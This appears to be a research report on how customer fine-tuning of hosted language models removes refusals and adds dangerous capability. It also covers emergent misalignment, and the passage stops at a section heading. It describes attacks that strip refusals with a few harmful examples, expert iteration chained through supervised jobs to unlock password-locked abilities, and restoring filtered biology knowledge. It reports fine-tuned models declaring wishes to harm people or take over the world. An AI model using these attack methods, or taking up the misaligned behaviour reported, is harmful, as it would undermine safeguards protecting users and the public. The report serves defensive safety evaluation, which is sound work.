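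A cap on total training low enough to stop the attack with the ten obedience examples would also stop ordinary jobs. In that attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harm rate of 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten, so stopping at three would have avoided most of the damage. But OpenAI's weather-lookup job also used ten examples for ten epochs. A job with the recommended minimum of 50 examples shows the model 150 examples in three epochs, more than the 100 shown in the ten-epoch attack. A limit on epochs alone would be even weaker, because customers can copy examples within the file.

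*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments as evidence that just 100 benign examples can also severely degrade safety. In some of those experiments, researchers looked for the most damaging examples, so 100 randomly chosen customer complaints would probably do less damage.

Fraser and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the training process. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had generated, and trained the same model on them. The harm rate was only slightly above the original model's, and much lower than after training on the datasets' own answers. After one epoch on the Dolly questions, it was even lower than the original model's. Since the questions were the same, the difference must come mostly from the answers, and in particular from how much they differ from what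 the model would have produced anyway, which a cap on the number of examples does not limit.

### Epochs

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that harm rises with the number of epochs. They trained each model on the 100 harmful examples, on school maths problems (the GSM8K dataset), and on plain-English questions paired with database queries. The table shows harm rates after standard supervised fine-tuning, without any defence.

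| Data | Model | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Database queries | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
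| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

With harmful data, the model's refusal behaviour is almost gone after five epochs. With the other two datasets, database queries and maths, the harm rate is still rising at twenty. The harm rate is higher with database queries than with maths, but the difference could come from the content, the amount of training, or both. The database query dataset has more than 60,000 examples, while the maths dataset has fewer than 8,000. If the researchers used all of both, five epochs of database queries involved about twice as many training examples, counting repeats, as twenty epochs of maths.

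Other studies do not find a steady rise. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA and tested them after each of five epochs. The harm rate generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. For both models with 8 billion weights, it finished close to where it started.

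These results conflict less than they appear to. Both groups trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same maths problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the harm rate rose from 5.1% to 6.9% in the version that was best at maths. Zhang and colleagues found a rise from 1.5% to 7.6% after five epochs. Both increases are modest, and the larger increases came after more epochs than Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested.

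*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training for three or five epochs instead of one seldom made much difference to how often models complied with harmful requests in English. For some small models, a single epoch had already undone most of the safety training. In several other languages, longer training made some models comply less often. The authors guess that these models were becoming less capable in general and could no longer write answers coherent enough to be harmful.

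This kind of overtraining can also mislead the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on multiple-choice science questions, which are answered with a single letter. The models then tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter too, and the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Qwen-3-4B's harm rate appeared to rise from 27% to 49%, but the increase reflects the judge's errors more than a change in the model's harmfulness. A tester who relied on the harm rate alone could mistake a broken model for the worst case.

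Testers should therefore include models from early in training as well as the final ones. Microsoft's customers can deploy a model from partway through an epoch, so they could deploy one from even a brief early peak. Customers with ordinary aims will usually prefer a later model. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, task accuracy was generally highest after the fifth epoch.

### Learning rate and batch size

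In 2023, Qi and colleagues also varied the settings for fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cutting the batch size from 128 to as few as 16 both generally increased harm. A batch size of 16 means eight times as many steps per epoch as 128, and makes each step more erratic. The more the weights change, the more likely the model is to lose behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

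*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes much of the loss of safety to poor training settings. On several Llama models and three ordinary datasets, better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, without making the models worse at their tasks. The researchers measured safety by keyword matching, which typically means searching answers for stock refusal phrases. That method can't distinguish a harmful answer from a useless one, so some of the improvement may come from the models giving fewer useless answers.

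The paper disputes the common belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) defend something close to that belief in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, with a theory of how much safety a model must lose to gain capability. Both papers can be partly right, because a job with bad settings can lose safety without gaining capability. Better settings would avoid that loss even if some trade-off remained.

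Good training settings do not always make up for bad data. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models more resistant to attack by training them on another model's answers. The training made them less resistant instead, and no learning rate in the range the researchers tried improved safety overall.

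The limits on learning rate allow larger changes than those that mattered in these experiments. Qi and colleagues saw a difference when they multiplied the rate by 2.5, and AWS lets customers multiply the Nova default by ten. This is a good reason to test the upper part of AWS's range, though it doesn't prove the range is unsafe, because the same rate can have different effects on different models. At some higher rate, training ruins the model altogether, so the most harmful rate is probably high but below that point.

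Careful defaults should help customers who want to keep the model's refusals, but they will not stop a customer who wants to remove those refusals and can change the settings. A low maximum learning rate would slow that customer down, though extra training steps could probably make up for much of this.

### Adapter size and type

There is little direct evidence on how LoRA rank affects refusals. *SPQR* (2025) compared ranks of 4, 8 and 16 and found that higher ranks reduced safety more, but it tested image generators, not language models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained language models at ranks 16 and 64, but their curves for each epoch average the results from both ranks. A provider that wants to know whether Google's maximum of 8 or 16 protects refusals would have to run the comparison itself.

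There are reasons to doubt that limiting an adapter's rank protects refusals. The ten-example attack in *RefusalGuard* used LoRA, so freezing the original weights does not by itself prevent harm. Zhang and colleagues found that the weight changes affecting safety lay along relatively few directions, whereas those for maths and coding were spread over many more. If refusals depend on so few directions, even a low-rank adapter could probably disturb them. A tight limit on rank might then interfere with useful training before it protected refusals, though nobody has shown this by training a hosted model on harmful data at ranks of 1 or 2.

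Comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning have had mixed results. In *SPQR*, image generators generally stayed safer with LoRA than with training that changed all of the main network's weights. The distillation experiments that backfired did so under both methods. *SaLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA, all weakened safety even when the training data contained nothing harmful.

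The type of adapter seems to matter more than its size. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) used four methods to train four open models on ordinary conversations, then evaluated the 235 resulting versions. LoRA and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal signals, did less damage than two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and instead train artificial "words" to put before each request. These last two methods often train far fewer numbers than LoRA does, so the count of trained weights is a poor guide to the risk. On most hosted services the provider picks the method, so its testers know which one to use.

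### The starting model and the kind of training

The same fine-tuning job can affect two models very differently. In the experiments by Taraghi and colleagues, Gemma lost the most safety, Llama was fairly stable, Qwen improved slightly and Mistral varied the most. In the distillation experiments, the Gemma family also had unusually large losses, and models with 12 to 14 billion weights degraded, as smaller ones did. A larger model is not necessarily a safer starting point, and a provider can't assume that results for one model it offers apply to another.

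How the developer trained the model to refuse also makes some difference. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that preference training initially produced safer models than supervised training, but later supervised jobs still noticeably eroded their safety. How much safety the models kept depended on the starting model. When jobs are chained, a model that passed its tests after the first job may therefore do worse after the second.

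Nearly all the experiments concern supervised fine-tuning by the customer. They provide little evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning, the only method Microsoft offers for GPT-5, so a provider shouldn't assume that the results apply to both methods.

### Where the worst case lies

The largest fine-tuning job a provider permits is unlikely to be the one that weakens refusals most. With harmful data, models come close to the maximum harm rate after a few epochs on ten to a hundred examples. A job of 2 billion token passes could hardly raise the rate further, and might make the model less coherent. With ordinary data, more training can keep raising the harm rate, as Zhang and colleagues found over twenty epochs, but their highest figure, 62%, is well below the rate that harmful data produced in five epochs.

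A search for the worst case should therefore start with many small jobs that differ mainly in their data, and then vary the epochs and learning rate. It should also repeat jobs, because one run per setting could easily rank two settings in the wrong order. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly for four epochs with five random seeds, which change details of training such as the order of the examples. The resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests.

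At the 2023 price, a search like this with a thousand ten-example jobs would cost less than $200, though testing the resulting models would cost considerably more. A harder problem than cost is that most of the experiments change one setting at a time. A combination such as a low learning rate with many epochs might remove refusals and leave the model more competent than a short job with a high learning rate would, making it more dangerous even if its harm rate were no higher.

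## How much dangerous capability can fine-tuning add within the limits?

Fine-tuning might make a model better at dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into computer systems, as well as remove its refusals. How much training this takes depends on what the model already knew. A handful of examples may be enough to bring out an ability the model has but doesn't normally show, while a customer may need hundreds of millions of token passes to teach it knowledge the developer kept out of the original training. Microsoft's limit of 2 billion token passes per job is high enough to allow both.

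### Bringing out hidden ability

Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because researchers don't know what there is to find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities on purpose. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned each model without the password and checked how close it came to its performance with the password.

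On coding and maths problems, training on a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred answers, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less than a full solution. Training on one type of problem usually recovered performance on other types, so a customer might not need examples of the dangerous task itself.

The quality of the training answers mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained on answers from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the level the password unlocked, however many answers they used. Customers who want help with a task beyond their expertise face the same problem, since they can't write good answers to train on.

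Someone who can recognise a good answer can use a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration. In each round, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems and then trained it on the 64 best attempts. This recovered most of the hidden coding performance over up to 50 rounds. It worked much less well on maths, where the locked model imitated a very weak one that hardly ever solved a problem, leaving few successes to train on.

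Customers can run expert iteration even on models that the host offers only for supervised fine-tuning. Each round needs a way to send prompts to the model and a supervised job with 64 examples. Fifty rounds require a chain of 50 jobs, half the number Microsoft allows per resource. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning access is enough to start using such methods, although they think more complex behaviour may require an AI lab's expertise.

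These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it usually is. The models had only about 7 billion weights, and the researchers had trained them to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models trained with the password lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, though that was still not much.

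### How much an adapter can learn

Teaching a model new knowledge takes more data than bringing out a hidden ability, and with LoRA the knowledge also has to fit into the adapter. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. After four epochs on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, the rank-16 model solved 35.8% of a separate set of programming problems, the rank-64 model 41.7% and the rank-256 model 49.8%. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight epochs. Maths needed less adapter capacity, and rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning.

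LoRA did worse when the researchers trained on raw text. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the rank-256 LoRA model solved 22.4% of the programming problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3%. Full fine-tuning had reached about 22% after 4 billion tokens.

A Microsoft customer could fit the amount of training in any of the question-and-answer experiments into a single job, because even 16 epochs came to fewer than 2 billion tokens, counting repeats. The longest runs on raw text would take at least ten jobs in sequence.

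It is possible to estimate roughly when an adapter runs out of room. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's article from September 2025, cites earlier work which found that neural networks can store about two bits of information per weight. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million weights. A rank-8 adapter then has about 24 million and can store

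24,000,000 × 2 = 48 million bits.

Memorising a typical training text takes about one bit per token, so the adapter can memorise about 48 million tokens. A full file on Google's service holds about 250 million tokens. If Google's adapter size means LoRA rank, its limit of 8 for some Gemini models could therefore restrict how much a customer can teach them.

This limit is soft. In Thinking Machines' experiments, small adapters kept learning after they reached capacity, but less efficiently. Customers also seldom need a model to memorise every word of a file, and a model with larger matrices has a larger adapter at the same rank.

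Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, which seems to conflict with the coding results of Biderman and colleagues. This may be partly because Thinking Machines measured how well a model predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues counted the problems it solved, which is closer to what a safety tester wants to know. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it includes the same findings in *lora primer*, part of the documentation for its own fine-tuning service. Baseten (2025), another company that offers fine-tuning, trained models to write up medical consultations and found that ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 long examples, while rank 8 and above did not.

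A limit on rank probably makes no difference to reinforcement fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained models on maths problems and found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The usual reinforcement methods give the model one score for a whole answer, which provides about one bit of information, whereas a supervised example provides information with every token of the answer. Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided roughly 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had almost ten times as many weights as there were bits.

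By the same reasoning, token counts are a poor measure of how much a model can learn from reinforcement fine-tuning. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, the model generates 40 million tokens, but the grader returns only 8,000 scores, which carry about 8,000 bits. That is too little to convey a textbook's worth of new facts, but it may well be enough to make a model reliably use a method it previously used only occasionally.

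### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it was planning to release. OpenAI assumed that the attacker could run reinforcement learning, collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

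They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it did not get worse at difficult science questions. In a similar example from *Bait* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-20b stopped refusing a hacking question after harmful reinforcement training.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked on problems. The training data included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, internal datasets (one on practical laboratory know-how) and the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

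The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser, which suggests that the training added little biological knowledge.

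For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from school and university competitions and some of unrated difficulty, and gave it a command line and a browser. On professional-level puzzles that it had not trained on, its score rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions did not help, and no other method they tried added more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

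OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which it had placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at the High level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three, and it never beat o3 on cybersecurity. In separate biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's open-weight model, with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level in either field.

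OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had a reason to be satisfied with a low result, but it used its most effective training methods and published the possible shortcomings of its work. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so gpt-oss probably looks more dangerous by comparison than it was.

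A hosted customer could repeat much of this study. The table assumes that the data get past the host's checks.

| Part of the study | Could a hosted customer repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Training on public biology questions or hacking puzzles | Yes |
| Using another model to insert errors into protocols | Yes, if that model cooperates |
| Rewarding compliance with harmful requests | Probably, with a suitable grader |
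| Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions | Yes, if the host offers supervised training for the model |
| Training on OpenAI's internal biology and browsing data | No, but a customer could collect substitutes |
| Reinforcement learning with a live browser or command line | Only if the service can run these tools during training |
| Changing the reinforcement learning method itself | No |
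| Giving the finished model tools and repeated attempts | Yes |

Nothing in the table strictly requires having the weights. The important difference is control over training, especially whether the model can use tools while it trains. A customer whose model can only write answers for a grader during training could still connect the finished model to a browser, but could not train it to browse better.

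A provider has its own training system and far more data than most customers, so a study like OpenAI's on a model it offers for fine-tuning should give a cautious estimate of what customers could achieve with that model. OpenAI's result for gpt-oss can't replace that test, because a stronger starting model may need only a small improvement to reach a dangerous level.

### Knowledge the developer left out

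The documents that OpenAI didn't add back might have made a difference. Other researchers have tested a similar question by filtering a subject out of a model's original training data and then trying to teach the model that subject through fine-tuning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dual-use biology, but about as well on other subjects.

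O'Brien and colleagues next attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The two epochs totaled 305 million tokens, including repeats, so this figure can be compared directly with a limit on token passes. Each step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens in total, so the training took more than 9,000 steps. They round this to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant over that amount of training, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after the original training.

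Microsoft's limit is still far too high to prevent such an attack:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 305,000,000 ≈ 6.6.

One job could fit the whole attack more than six times over. One epoch of data would be about 150 million tokens, slightly more than Microsoft's largest file can hold, so the customer might have to shorten the dataset or split it between two jobs. Nova's provisional limits allow more than ten times as many token passes as the attack used.

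The attack also needed little computing power, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get. They report that the document collection and related test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, though these cover only fairly harmless subjects that stand in for dangerous ones. A customer who wanted to teach a model to make an actual weapon would need information that is harder to find and check.

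The attacks might have done better with different settings. Two of the four runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA, apparently at the same learning rate, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress knowledge during the original training, therefore tunes the attacker's learning rate before measuring how much fine-tuning a model needs to match an unfiltered one.

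Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A customer using a hosted model could supply documents in the same way without fine-tuning it.

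Newer research supports the finding that missing knowledge is hard to restore. *DETER* reports that Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that this worked better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering in protein models with up to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others, and the larger models' predictions of viral proteins worsened more.

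Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much fine-tuning it would take to teach a leading commercial model a dangerous subject. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not very capable, and a more capable model might learn the same material from less data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst behaviour of a model that attackers can modify.

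### Which limits restrict capability

The choice of starting model probably matters most. In OpenAI's study, the biology gains came mainly from removing refusals and using a browser, and the model's general weaknesses limited its hacking. A stronger model may not have those weaknesses, and limits on data or adapter size would not reduce the capability it already has. A provider can therefore learn much of what it needs to know by testing the strongest model it offers for fine-tuning, with refusals removed and good tools available.

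The training method determines what kind of improvement is possible. Reinforcement learning, the only option for GPT-5 and o4-mini at Microsoft, can strengthen a model's existing abilities but teaches it very little new information. Customers can use supervised jobs to teach the GPT-4.1 models new facts, and can chain these jobs to imitate reinforcement learning. No model on Microsoft's May 2026 list supports both methods, so customers cannot train a model on examples and then run a reinforcement job on the result. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, that combination often worked faster than reinforcement learning alone.

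A limit on total data could do more to stop customers from adding knowledge to a model than to stop them from removing its refusals. A limit of 100 million token passes would be a third of what O'Brien and colleagues used, but 13 times what a job with 5,000 examples of 500 tokens needs for three epochs, so most customers would probably never notice it. The limit would have to cover the combined total of all the successive jobs behind a model, and the provider would have to test how much its own models can learn within it. It would not prevent the recovery of hidden ability, which takes very few examples.

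Adapter size, or rank, matters mainly for supervised training on large datasets. Google's maximum of 8 or 16 might slow such training. One AWS fine-tuning guide lists ranks from 8 to 128, although the Bedrock settings for Nova don't include rank. The guide also includes an option for customers to merge a finished adapter into the model's weights. If a host does this between chained jobs, the rank limit no longer applies to their combined change.

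## What do customers usually train, and how safe are the results?

Nobody outside the companies that run fine-tuning services knows what their customers usually train. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and AWS publish advice and worked examples, but none of them seems to have published a breakdown of jobs by size, method or purpose. The best substitute, though a poor one, is the modified models that people share openly. In the small sample that researchers have tested, some models with ordinary purposes became much less safe, while others began refusing harmless requests.

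### What the companies disclose

OpenAI says it sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples, though the right number varies greatly. It suggests that customers start with 50, add more if those help, and rethink the task if they don't. So many first fine-tuning jobs are probably small, but customers who succeed have a reason to run larger ones.

Microsoft lists six main uses: learning the language of a field such as medicine or law, doing a specific task better, matching a house style, following formatting rules, complying with company policy, and adapting to a language or dialect. It doesn't say how common each one is, and the list may partly reflect what Microsoft hopes to sell.

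Microsoft's worked example trains GPT-4.1 to summarise medical research articles, using a public dataset. The sample code sets three epochs, a batch size of one and a learning-rate multiplier of 1.0. That multiplier is five times the highest value Microsoft recommends elsewhere. Customers often copy sample code, so typical jobs may use higher learning rates than the guidance suggests. Microsoft reports that accuracy rose from 70–80% to 88–95%, but it doesn't explain how it measured accuracy and gives no safety results.

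The companies could disclose much more without revealing customers' data. OpenAI, for example, could use its job records to produce a table of jobs by size and method. A breakdown by purpose would be harder because someone would have to classify the training files.

OpenAI's records are also becoming less representative, because organisations that tried fine-tuning and gave up can no longer create jobs. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. The shutdown comes eight days after the last day for new jobs, which leaves little time to study what customers made from them.

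### Public fine-tunes as a substitute

Hugging Face is a website where people share models, including modified versions of open-weight ones. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found 2,688 modified versions of models from four popular families of small models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They had a language model read the 1,298 descriptions that contained relevant keywords, and it judged that 1,067 stated the task, 362 named the training data and 147 mentioned safety. So even for public models, it is often impossible to tell what somebody trained and why.

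Han and Takahashi hand-picked models from two of the families and compared each with the developer's own instruction-trained version on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points, where negative is worse. "Safety" is the share of harmful requests and attacks that the model resists, and "harmless requests" is the share of harmless requests that it accepts.

| Family | Purpose of the fine-tuning | Safety | Harmless requests |
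|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Conversation, with content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| | Using software tools (first model) | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| | Using software tools (second model) | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| | Step-by-step instruction following | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
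| | Screening content | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| | Using software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| | Following harmful instructions | −2.7 | −18.6 |

Apart from the two deliberately unsafe models, six models became less safe and three became safer. The average change was a loss of 1.6 points, but individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 18.5. A model's stated purpose was a poor predictor of how its safety changed. The Llama model trained on content-safety data had the largest loss, and the Qwen model for competitive programming lost far more safety than the one trained on harmful instructions. The Qwen model with the largest gain also refused many more harmless requests, so it may simply have become more likely to refuse any request.

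Some of these numbers are hard to believe. One Llama model's safety score fell by only 1.9 points even though somebody had deliberately removed its refusals. Part of the problem may be the three language models that judged the answers. When Han and Takahashi checked the judges on answers from models with a patch they had developed to restore safety, all three agreed only about 22% of the time. Differences of a few points in the table probably mean very little.

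Han and Takahashi say their sample is not random. They favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Their averages for Llama also count the version from before instruction training as a fine-tune, which raises the average loss of safety from 3.1 points to 4.9.

Even a random sample from Hugging Face would differ from the jobs on a hosted service. People choose which models to share, and a company that trains on its customer records will normally keep the model private. Models on Hugging Face are often small, and no host has screened their training data or tested the results before release. Someone who wants an uncensored model can make one openly from published weights, so such models are probably more common on Hugging Face than among paying customers. These differences mostly make public fine-tunes look less safe than hosted ones. But a hosted customer with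 bad intentions wouldn't publish the resulting model, so a survey of public models would miss it.

### How much one test result depends on chance

A provider could avoid the problems of public models by running a few typical fine-tuning jobs itself. But a single job may give a misleading result, as Fraser and colleagues showed by repeating the same fine-tuning with trivial changes. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 questions and answers from either Alpaca or Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds and saving a model after each of its five epochs. They also trained Llama on its own answers, which brought the total to 150 saved models.

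They sent each model 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test that covers 44 kinds of harm, and measured the share it fulfilled. The largest gap between seeds was the one already mentioned, from 73% to 82% for Llama after four epochs on Dolly.

This allows a rough estimate of how far chance can move a result. If results follow a normal distribution, the range of five results is on average about 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of nine points implies a standard deviation of about

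9 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 3.9 points.

The difference between two single jobs then has a standard deviation of 3.9 × √2 ≈ 5.5 points. Two jobs with identical data and settings would differ by more than five points over a third of the time. This was the most extreme case in the study, so most jobs should vary less. Still, a provider that ran one job with each of two datasets and found a five-point gap couldn't conclude that one dataset was safer. With a pass mark between 73% and 82%, whether the job passed could have depended on the seed.

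Results also vary with temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into each answer. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token. The fine-tuned Llama models were on average more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. At 0.7, the same model can give different answers to the same request. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model refused once and wrote racist abuse another time. Customers can usually choose the temperature, so a test at one setting covers only some of the behavior they will see.

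Refusal counts are also a poor measure of how bad the answers are. Fine-tuning Mistral on Dolly made its hateful answers more toxic, according to an automatic toxicity score. Fine-tuning Llama on the same data made it fulfill more requests, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. For example, one of its supposed insults was a harmless remark about the economy.

The variation between runs matters more here than the size of the safety loss. Fraser and colleagues describe their open models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions from before instruction training. If they used those versions, some of the extra harmful answers may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than losing refusals.

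Their results with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had presumably trained to refuse, also varied considerably between seeds. One five-epoch job cost $37.95 with Dolly and $17.42 with Alpaca, so they repeated only the Alpaca job. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that their account had generated political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten of the test questions, which they then had to drop. A provider testing its own models would not have to pay these prices or drop the questions.

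### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, for example saying that it wanted to harm people or take over the world.

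The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The 6% rate is the fairer estimate.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither dataset produced the effect. The educational control suggests that flawed code alone isn't enough to cause it, and that the apparent reason for writing the code matters.

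The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

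Wang and colleagues also found the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became more misaligned as training continued.

The original result has been less consistent in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect with both random seeds. Bad advice seems to affect smaller models much more easily than insecure code does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. A provider that tested a small model only by training it on insecure code could therefore wrongly conclude that the model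 was immune.

### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text in its original training, including malicious ones. Imitating a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the imitation, including the character's other habits. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o associated with the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

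Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a fine-tuned model behaves worse on questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data. The average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and bad behaviour was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. If they are right, testers should concentrate on questions close to the customer's subject.

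Schreiber and Goldstein stress training length. In their experiments, models learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping on average 93% of what the model had learned about the task. This could give providers a convenient remedy, but it doesn't explain why extra training on insecure code causes misalignment and extra training on secure code doesn't. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this question as open.

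### Could an ordinary customer cause it by accident?

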